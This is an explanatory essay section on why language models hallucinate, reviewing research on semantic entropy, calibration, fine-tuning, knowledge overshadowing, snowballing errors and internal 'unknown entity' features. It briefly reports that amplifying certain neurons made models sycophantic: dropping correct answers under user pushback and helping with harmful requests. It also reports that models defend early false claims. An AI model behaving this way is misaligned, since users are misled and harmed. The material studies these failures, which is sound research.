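Calibration concerns averages over groups of answers. To test whether wrong answers in particular have a wide spread, researchers usually report a score called AUROC. For semantic entropy, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

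Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers from six post-trained models in the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five datasets of factual questions and simple arithmetic problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, and 0.698 for P(True). The tests counted all wrong answers, including the consistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect. The researchers concluded that arbitrary errors are a principal category of errors, which is a fair reading of the results for those models, now several generations old.

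Results from 2026 vary widely. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and found AUROCs between 0.752 and 0.884. *BEACON* (2026), which combines 31 signals in one detector, reports only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its own benchmark, against 0.825 for the best run of the full detector. The low figure deserves some caution because the paper proposes a competing method, but it is a reason not to assume that good results on trivia will hold elsewhere.

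The share of errors that a method catches depends on how many right answers it is allowed to flag by mistake, so an AUROC doesn't give that share directly. The last column below roughly estimates it from the AUROC, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width and that the cut-off flags 10% of right answers.

| Test of semantic entropy | AUROC | Wrong answers caught (rough estimate) |
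|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 66% |
| Phillips and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 56% |
| Phillips and colleagues, Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 51% |
| Farquhar and colleagues, average | 0.790 | 44% |
| Phillips and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 37% |
| *BEACON* | 0.595 | 17% |

On this estimate, the method catches between about a third and two thirds of the wrong answers on TriviaQA. The errors it misses include some with a moderate spread that still falls below the cut-off, as well as those with almost no spread. So the share of errors with almost no spread is smaller than the share the method misses, but these figures don't show by how much.

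Some wrong answers have almost no measurable spread. For Qwen3 4B, Phillips and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of TriviaQA questions had a semantic entropy close to zero, and that the model answered some of these correctly and others incorrectly. No cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. They don't report what share of all the wrong answers fell in this group.

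They also show the practical effect of such errors by using entropy to decide which of Ministral 8B's answers to a set of biomedical questions to release. They could not get the error rate among the released answers down to 15% without withholding almost every answer, because some of the lowest-entropy answers were wrong. Adding a classifier that uses the model's internal activity lowered the error rate, so entropy doesn't capture all the information in the model about whether an answer is right.

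*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) found that the models' certainty exceeded the paper's threshold in 10–40% of errors. The paper used only questions that the models could otherwise answer and prompts designed to induce errors, so this figure doesn't apply to hallucinations in general.

The probability a model assigns to its answer being true has similar limits. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, computed this probability, called P(True), for answers from Qwen3-14B and adjusted it to match the model's accuracy on 500 trivia questions. They then released an answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded a cut-off, 65% in one test and 85% in another. On new TriviaQA questions, this filter released answers to 20.2% of the questions on average, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A separately trained selector released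 answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong.

The scoring rule penalized mistakes, and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, both methods scored worse than a system that never answered. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA only, so this result shows how poorly such an adjustment can carry over to other questions. Their automatic grading may also have marked some valid answers as wrong, though the TriviaQA result held up in a partial check by people.

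### Why a calibrated model can be firmly wrong

It is tempting to infer that if a model is well calibrated, its errors must be guesses. But a calibrated model that gives 95% to each of 100 answers should get about five of them wrong, and none of those five has much of a spread. How many of a model's errors are of this kind depends on how often it is so confident. Take two imaginary models, both perfectly calibrated, that answer 1,000 questions each:

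| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given 95% probability | 600 | 900 |
| Other answers | 400 at 20% | 100 at 50% |
| Wrong answers in total | 350 | 95 |
| Wrong answers given 95% probability | 30 | 45 |
| Share of errors with little spread | 9% | 47% |
| AUROC of the model's probabilities | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Both models have an ECE of zero. Most of Model A's errors are guesses by the spread criterion, while nearly half of Model B's are not. Model B has also learned more facts. As a model learns more facts, it guesses less often, so firm errors can make up a larger share of its errors even if its calibration stays perfect.

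The last row also shows that a method can measure the spread well and still have an AUROC below 1. We know every probability exactly in this example, but the scores are only 0.90 and 0.74. Of the answers that Model A gives 20% probability, 80 are right by luck, and these lucky guesses lower its AUROC just as its confident errors do.

To tell whether a particular answer was a guess, someone has to sample or compute the model's distribution over answers to that question. Good calibration helps to interpret the result, but only for the mix of questions on which researchers measured it. Suppose a model gives 70% to its favourite answer on each of 100 questions, and that it is right on all 70 questions about geography and wrong on all 30 about popular myths. Its calibration over the 100 questions is perfect, yet on the myths it is 70% confident and always wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues would not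 be surprised if even base models were miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, because its questions are not typical of the models' training text.

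## Are made-up answers extrapolated from learned patterns?

On the extrapolation view, a language model learns general patterns in training as well as particular facts, and when it lacks a fact, it uses the patterns to produce an answer that fits. Asked for a birthday it doesn't know, it can still give a date, and some dates are more typical than others. Asked for the title of a machine learning dissertation, it can make one up in the style of the field, as ChatGPT did for Adam Kalai's.

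*`Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions* (2025) compares hallucination to the way online shops recommend products. A shop can keep a table of ratings with a row for each customer and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because most customers have rated only a few items. A popular method finds simple patterns in the existing ratings and uses them to fill in every empty cell. The same calculation produces both the good predictions and the baffling ones. On this account, a made-up fact is a filled-in cell that is false. The paper applies the account only to fabrications, not to errors that a model copies from its training text.

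*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) presents a similar view as a rebuttal of OpenAI's. It says that invented references "fit the form of genuine references", and that a model asked about an obscure person fills the gaps with invented details. Both points seem right, but they don't contradict Kalai and colleagues. Their scoring argument is meant to explain why a model answers instead of abstaining, while extrapolation explains which answer it gives, so both could apply to the same made-up title.

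### Is extrapolation a way of guessing?

People also guess by following patterns. Someone who has to name the capital of an unfamiliar country may pick the largest city they know of there, and we would still call that a guess. So extrapolating from patterns can be a way of guessing.

Whether an extrapolated answer meets the spread criterion depends on how far the pattern narrows the options. Suppose someone asks a model about an imaginary man called Giovanni Bianchi. His name gives almost no clue to his birthday, so the model should spread its probability over the whole year. But the name is a good clue to his native language, and the model might give Italian a probability of 95%. Only the birthday would count as a guess by this criterion, even though the model has never read about the man.

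When learned patterns barely narrow the options, the model should spread its probability over many answers. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) supports this. The paper trained a model on synthetic biographies and tested it on people who were not in the training set. For these people, the model's most likely answer had a lower probability than for people it had seen, and its predictions had higher entropy. The paper concludes that such hallucinations can be detected, but only "to some extent".

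In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the extrapolation view more directly by asking models about things the researchers had invented, such as a company called Dalete Systems. The right response was to decline, so any specific answer counted as a hallucination. They expected models to make up answers more readily for relations in which a single rule connects subjects to answers throughout, such as the relation between landmarks and countries.

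The rule works on the model's internal representations. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. For each relation, Lu and colleagues took real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and fitted a rule of this form:

ô = Ws + b

Here s is the representation of the subject, ô is the predicted representation of the answer, and W and b are the same for every pair in the relation. The researchers tested the rule on pairs they had not used to fit it. Their linearity score is the average of cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o), where o is the representation of the true answer and the cosine of two representations is 1 when they point the same way. A high score means a rule fitted to some landmarks also works for others.

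| Question about an invented subject | Linearity of the relation | Example of a made-up answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems? | 0.62 | Golan Vekstein |
| What constellation is Bolo-03459 part of? | 0.92 | Scorpius |
| What country is Tedoso Hall in? | 0.94 | United States |

Four post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each received 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The more linear a relation was, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with a correlation of 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model. In a separate test with real subjects, wrong answers were more often of the right type when the relation was more linear. For example, one answer named Nike, a real company, as the maker of a product called the iISO flash shoe. For less linear relations, the models more often invented names, such as a nonexistent Salomon Menuhin as the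 father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin.

This fits the extrapolation view well, because the structure that yields the right country for a real landmark could also yield one for a made-up landmark. But the number of possible answers might also explain it. There are only about 200 countries and any number of possible names for a CEO, so a person might be more willing to guess a country too. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still mattered when they controlled for simple measures of how concentrated the possible answers were. They acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two explanations or show that the rule causes the answers. They also ran the models at temperature 0, so an answer of "United States" could have had a probability of 30% or 99%.

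### What fine-tuning teaches a model to say

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a smaller set of examples, can also determine how it answers when it doesn't know something. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that this depends most on the examples about things the base model doesn't know. They worked with Llama 2 7B, now an old model.

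During fine-tuning, a model sees questions together with the answers it should give. If it learned a fact in pretraining, it can connect the question to the answer fairly easily. With an unfamiliar question it has little to go on, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues write the best such response as:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

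The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the target answer or reward for example i, and L is the loss. P_unf is the single answer distribution with the lowest total loss across those examples. The researchers call it an intelligent "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it when given new unfamiliar questions.

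To test this, they measured how well the base model did on each of a set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They then varied the answers given for the unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data.

| Training answers for unfamiliar questions | Responses to new questions as they became less familiar |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D equally often | probabilities approached 25% for each letter |
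| B half the time and C half the time | probabilities approached 50% for B and 50% for C |
| the correct trivia answers | more and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" | more and more "I don't know" |

Another trivia model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were not linked to unfamiliar questions. Its responses did not vary with familiarity, so it mattered which questions had those answers, not just how many did.

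Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so picking at random among four options earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining earned −3, which is worse than picking at random, the model increasingly picked at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, it increasingly abstained on these questions.

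The even split between four letters and the split between B and C both meet the spread criterion, but a fallback can also be narrow. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to rate answers from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct). If all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, the models' ratings of other unfamiliar answers moved towards 1, even when those answers were wrong. A rating close to 1 has almost no spread, although it comes from the same kind of fallback as the even split.

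Later work bears on this result only indirectly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. They fine-tuned a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't. Its accuracy on other facts it could recall beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy ended at about 96%.

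Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with a model's stored facts about similar things. After the model learned that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no errors. These results do not fit another explanation, close to Kang and colleagues' account, that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. If that were the cause, the damage should be similar whatever the new facts were about.

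Kang and colleagues could still be right about questions that a model could never answer. But the newer experiments show that unfamiliar examples can also produce false answers by damaging what the model had learned, rather than by teaching it how to fill a gap. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether these errors meet the spread criterion, because a damaged fact could leave the model uncertain between Italy and Greece or confident in Greece.

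### Firm errors about known facts

Simhi and colleagues looked for high-certainty hallucinations, false answers to which a model gives high probability, on questions that the same model can answer. They identified them in three steps:

1. They asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly throughout.
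2. They put a short text before the question and kept the cases in which the greedy answer was now wrong. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob take a hard test.
3. They measured the model's certainty in the wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by the gap between the two likeliest first tokens, and by semantic entropy.

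The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Unless a measure separates them perfectly, some wrong answers are likely to fall on the certain side, so how many did and how far above the threshold they were matter more than whether any did.

The 10–40% of errors that passed the threshold were not all equally firm. For the base version of Mistral-7B with the child's text, the threshold for the first token was a probability of 50%, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. An answer whose first token has a probability of 55% leaves plenty of room for rivals, so some of these errors could still be guesses by the spread criterion. The post-trained version gives stronger evidence, because about 20% of its errors had a first-token probability of 90% or more. Most of those probably fail the criterion. (A likely first token doesn't quite settle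 it, since "New" could begin New York or New Orleans, but some errors also had low semantic entropy.)

The high-certainty errors also recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced such an error with at least one of the two introductory texts did so with both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was about 5%. The larger of two Gemma models was about as certain in its errors as the smaller one, and sometimes slightly more.

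The Alice and Bob text is an awkward test of whether errors are guesses, because it tells the model that guessing is better than not answering and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The child's text has neither problem and still produced high-certainty errors.

Kim and colleagues call a wrong answer a semantic illusion if the model can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training. They suggest that associations in the prompt can make a wrong answer seem to fit. This is still a kind of pattern-following, but the model isn't missing the fact. The extrapolation view therefore needs to include cases where a pattern overrides a fact the model has learned, as well as cases where it fills in for a missing one.

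### When a common association displaces a rarer fact

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe one way this could happen. In their example, a model has to name a famous singer in North Korea and answers "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. The words "North Korea" have such a strong association with him that "singer" has too little influence on the answer. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing, and they measure it with a ratio:

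R = HR / RR

The recall rate (RR) is the probability that the model gives the common answer when it is correct, such as "Kim Jong Un" to a question about a famous politician in North Korea. The hallucination rate (HR) is the probability that it gives the same answer to the rarer question, such as one about a famous singer there, where it is wrong. R is HR divided by RR. If the model answers "Kim Jong Un" to 90% of the questions about politicians and 45% of those about singers, R is 0.5. An R of 1 means that the distinguishing word makes no difference to how often the model gives that answer.

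To see what drives R, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, in which they could control how often each association appeared. They found a logarithmic relationship:

R = α log(P / P_c)

P is the number of training examples of the common association divided by the number of examples of the rarer one, and α and P_c are constants that the researchers fit to the results. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. HR can't exceed 100%, so the line must flatten eventually. R also rose with model size and with the proportion of the prompt that the two questions share. In the seven-word prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" differs from the question about politicians.

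The formula predicted the results of fine-tuning on more natural text with an average relative error of 8%, but both kinds of training used artificial facts. For large commercial models, Zhang and colleagues give only a few examples, and they couldn't examine those models' training data.

Overshadowing can produce errors with or without much spread. Suppose a model ignores the distinguishing word completely and gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training examples:

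| Common examples for each rare one | Probability of the common answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

At 2 to 1, the model is divided between two answers and meets the spread criterion, but at 100 to 1 it fails the criterion because it gives the wrong answer to the rarer question almost every time.

### Misconceptions in the training text

A model that repeats a common misconception has learned something false. Terven and colleagues mention such errors when they point out that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes these errors to associations a model forms when its training data contain outdated or false statements.

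A model that repeats a myth from its training text isn't extrapolating to anything new. Suppose 90% of the passages that mention a myth repeat it and 10% correct it. A base model that predicts this text well should give the myth a probability of roughly 90%, so its answer fails the spread criterion. If half the passages corrected the myth, the probability would be split evenly and the answer would meet the criterion. Even then, the spread would come from disagreement among the people who wrote the text, and the correct answer would have appeared many times in the training text.

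*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes the word "delusion" for false answers in which a model's estimated belief is above a threshold. According to the paper, these answers persist when the model sees evidence against them and are harder to remove than ordinary hallucinations. The term covers firmly learned misconceptions, which Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded from their 10–40% figure.

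### Defending an early mistake

A model's own text can also lead it into error, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now several generations old. In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the explanation. 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.

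Researchers wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds, about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with a certain background ever existed, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98% of the time. Such questions generally take more steps to answer than a model can carry out while producing one token. If the model writes "No" when the number is prime, the natural continuation is an explanation of why it is not prime, and any factors given in that explanation must be false.

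The researchers then took the false claims out of the explanations and asked about each in a new conversation, for example whether the number is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the models recognize their errors, because the right answer was in effect always "no", which favors a model inclined to say "no". Still, the false claims don't seem to come mainly from missing knowledge, because when the researchers told the models to think step by step before answering, errors about senators disappeared and the error rate for prime numbers fell to 10% or less.

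The model couldn't have worked out the answer by the first word, but in many cases it probably still gave either "Yes" or "No" most of the probability. GPT-4 was right on only 17% of the questions on average, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The error rates also stayed similarly high when the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6 and 0.9. If the models had been almost evenly divided between "Yes" and "No", sampling would have produced the right word much more often.

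The false explanation should be judged separately, because its probability depends on the word before it. After "No", a model might spread its probability over many pairs of factors, and the pair it gave would then be a guess by the spread criterion. But "No" already implies that the number has factors. Someone who sampled only continuations of "No" would find the model consistent on that point, even if "No" was only slightly more probable than "Yes".

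Snowballing may also affect longer texts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion parameters), and 2.85 times as likely in the largest (8 billion). Some of this could arise because a model has learned little about certain topics and makes many errors on them. In responses that contained both kinds of claim, where the model got at least part of the topic right, the ratios were smaller, at 1.08 and 1.71.

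A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more errors. If the smallest model made unsupported claims 60% of the time after an error and 47% of the time otherwise, its ratio would be 1.28. A larger model with rates of 40% and 14% would have a ratio of about 2.85, even though it made fewer errors in both situations. The comparison also can't prove that one false claim causes the next, because a model may be accurate about a person's career but not her childhood, and its errors would then cluster in the claims about her childhood.

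### Could a confident error still be a guess?

Someone who thinks hallucinations are guesses could reply that a confident answer may still be a guess from misleading evidence. A detective who finds a planted glove and names the wrong suspect may be quite sure of her answer, but she doesn't know who did it. On this view, "North Korea" points strongly to Kim Jong Un, and a model that answers based on that clue has guessed wrong.

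The reply is correct that a high probability does not prove knowledge. The model that might give "Italian" a 95% probability for Giovanni Bianchi was never trained on text about him, and Kang and colleagues' rating models became more confident about answers they could not judge. If "guess" means only an answer given without the necessary information, some guesses have nearly all the probability on one answer.

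Removing the misleading clue is one way to test the reply. A model that lacked the fact should then become unsure or give another wrong answer, while one that had the fact should often give the right answer.

The reply doesn't work for either group of errors. In snowballing, the clue is the first word of the model's own answer, and the models rejected most of their false claims once that word was removed. Simhi and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six without the introductory text, so the right answer was available. A child's request for help with a school project has no bearing on that answer, so it isn't even misleading evidence.

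Overshadowing is a closer case. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that compares the model's predictions for the full question with its predictions when certain words, such as "singer", are hidden:

log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

Here X is the full question, X′ is the version with the words hidden, and y is a possible next token. Subtracting the second term lowers the scores of answers that the model would give even with those words hidden. Without further training, the method raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on one set of overshadowed questions from 41.4% to 65.0%. The model must have had some of the information it needed, although lowering the score of a common answer also helps by elimination when the questions are designed to make that answer wrong. The questions it still got wrong may include facts it never learned, and for those the reply could be correct.

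When a model repeats a misconception, the error comes from what it learned in training, so there is no clue in the prompt to remove. We would ordinarily call a person who repeats a myth from a school textbook misinformed, but she would also be guessing if the model's answer counted as a guess based on misleading evidence in its training text.

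## Does the model register that it does not know?

When a language model makes up a birthday, its internal activity might differ from its activity when it gives a date it has learned. Researchers might be able to detect this difference even if it has no effect on whether the model answers, much as a doctor can find an infection in a patient's blood before the patient feels ill or acts any differently.

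The awareness criterion requires a model to register its uncertainty. This means that some internal state has to track whether the model has the answer, and the model has to use that state as a sign of uncertainty, for example by becoming more likely to decline. The model doesn't need to be conscious, but an internal difference that researchers can find isn't enough if the model doesn't use it this way.

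### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers and train a simple classifier on them, which they call a probe. To build a probe for errors, they ask a model many questions, grade the answers, and fit weights w and a constant b in the formula

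P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at a chosen token and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Then they test the probe on new questions.

If the probe beats chance, the activations contain information related to errors. But the researchers supplied the answer key and chose the probe's weights, and the model itself may not make the same calculation. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with errors. If a model is more accurate about film stars than about minor politicians, a probe could score well by distinguishing the two groups. Probes can even reach high accuracy on control tasks with random labels, as Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*.

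A sparse autoencoder avoids the answer key. This is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few patterns from a large collection:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each pattern d is a feature, and its a is how strongly it is active. For any one token, nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a label such as "unknown name". The label is their interpretation. A feature can also be active without affecting what the model writes.

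Researchers test whether a feature has an effect by intervening, or changing the activations while the model is running. They can strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of it, so that h becomes h + αd, or they can remove it. If strengthening a feature makes a model decline questions it would otherwise answer, the feature can cause refusals. With a large α, though, the model may behave in ways it never normally would. Removal is usually the better test of what a feature ordinarily does, because it takes away only what was already there.

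### Signs of error that the answer doesn't reflect

In early work on LLaMA models, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that the models' internal states differed between genuine and fabricated answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how much a probe could learn from such differences in four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They let the models answer freely and located the words that carried the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for telling right from wrong answers on TriviaQA, where 0.5 is chance:

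| Signal | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The third row is the most interesting for the awareness criterion because it shows that information about a coming error is present before the model starts to answer. That information might be about the question, such as how obscure its subject is, rather than about the model's own knowledge. The last row shows that the activations contain somewhat more information than the model's output scores, although the difference is small for Llama.

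The probes mostly failed to transfer between datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. The datasets included mathematics, film reviews and tests of gender bias as well as factual questions. The probes usually beat chance but rarely did better than the output scores alone, which need no training. Transfer was better between tasks that draw on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. So these models don't seem to have one internal mark of error that covers every kind of task, though they could still have one for missing facts.

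Errors that meet the spread criterion were the easiest to detect inside the model, while firm errors were much harder to distinguish from other cases. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognize different patterns of answers from a single response. When a model gave more than ten different answers to a question, the probes detected that pattern with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. When it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67.

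Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose the answer most likely to be correct from the 30. In some cases, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where Mistral mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, or where it gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. They conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still give an incorrect one.

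That conclusion is fair if "encode" means only that right and wrong answers leave different traces, but different traces don't show that the model registered its mistake. The probe compared 30 finished answers, whereas a model that writes one answer has nothing to compare it with. The trace is also clearest at the answer's tokens, after the model has written them. To use it, the model would have to go back and correct itself.

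### Do "hallucination neurons" register ignorance?

A neuron in a language model is a single unit within a layer, and a model with 4 billion parameters has several hundred thousand of them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the few that best predict hallucinations. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output as

contribution of neuron j = ‖output of neuron j‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖

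where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that a model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. Then they trained a probe with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and called the neurons that predicted false answers H-Neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, there were about 35 of them among some 348,000 neurons.

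The researchers tested six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Probes using the H-Neurons classified 70% to 84% of TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for probes using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The H-Neuron probes also did well on questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", except in Llama 3.1 8B, where they scored 43%, compared with 51% for the random neurons. Larger models also had the signal. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the H-Neuron probes scored 83% on TriviaQA and 97% on invented things.

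The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the corresponding base models, so the difference in their activity exists before post-training. But the interventions suggest that this difference may not represent a lack of knowledge. When Gao and colleagues amplified the H-Neurons, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises (one model described a cat's feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. They call this over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety.

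Gao and colleagues present over-compliance as the more basic tendency behind guessing. A model with this tendency would answer more questions than it should, whether or not it registered that it didn't know the answers. So if H-Neurons drive models to comply, they could predict hallucinations without showing whether the model registers uncertainty.

Later tests support the prediction better than the causal story. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version, with a stricter way of labelling answers. Their probes for Gemma had an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on NQ-Open. The interventions had much smaller effects:

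| Setting of the selected neurons | Gemma, accuracy on TriviaQA | MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Silenced | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Silencing the neurons made the model slightly less accurate, though the grading counted refusals as wrong, so the drop may include some extra refusals. Cavus and colleagues take the statistically significant drops as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if these neurons produced false answers, one might expect the model to become more accurate without them. In Gemma, silencing random neurons also caused a drop more than half as large. And 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets were highly correlated with neurons outside the selection, so the probe could have used others nearly as well to pick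 up the same signal, whatever it is.

The signal also fades outside factual questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such probes for five models on six kinds of task. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a probe was trained for and 0.563 on the others. Several of these tasks, such as finding security flaws in code or judging the tone of financial news, don't ask for facts, so errors on them are hardly hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions and found that a probe trained on TriviaQA for Gemma reached 0.87 on biomedical questions. As in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, the signal carries over best from one set of facts to another.

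### A familiarity signal that models use

The best evidence that models register missing knowledge comes from features that respond to names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Then they searched for features that were active for one group and not the other, scoring each feature by the difference between the two rates. A feature active for 90% of unknown subjects and 5% of known ones would score 0.85.

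Some features separated known from unknown subjects well for all four kinds of subject. One was active for "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-subject features were also active more often for songs released after the models' training data ended. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

Changing these features changed whether the models answered. Without intervention, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused some of the questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made it refuse nearly all of them, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-subject feature made it refuse slightly less often, and in one case it made up an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the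 larger Gemma model and in Llama.

These interventions added activity about twice the normal size of the activations, so they show what the features can do rather than what they usually do. The removal test is more convincing. When the researchers altered the 2B model so that no part of it could write the unknown-subject feature into the activations, refusals fell sharply, so the model had evidently been using the feature to decide when to decline.

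Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which has not been trained to decline questions. This suggests that pretraining produces the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names and that post-training connects it to refusals. A base model could then have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still make up a birthday, because it has not been trained to abstain in response to that signal. Even in a base model, the signal reduces how much later parts of the model attend to the name when they retrieve facts about it.

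In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method they used, which replaces parts of a model with more interpretable components trained to imitate them and traces the connections between features. The replacement only approximates the real model, so the researchers checked their findings by intervening on the real one.

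"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user addresses the assistant, whatever the question. When the model recognizes the subject, "known answer" features suppress that group and the model replies. This happens when it is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the same question is about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model apologizes.

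| Question | Usual reply | Change to the features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | declines | stronger "known answer" | a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | basketball | weaker "known answer" | sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | basketball | stronger "unknown name" | no refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | declines | stronger "known answer" | a made-up answer |
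| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | the wrong paper | much weaker "known answer" | declines |

The result in the third row did not fit the researchers' hypothesis, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers acknowledge that they have found only part of the mechanism, and they tested one model on a handful of questions. Still, their evidence agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' results on much smaller models from another company, and in both cases the model uses the signal in its own processing.

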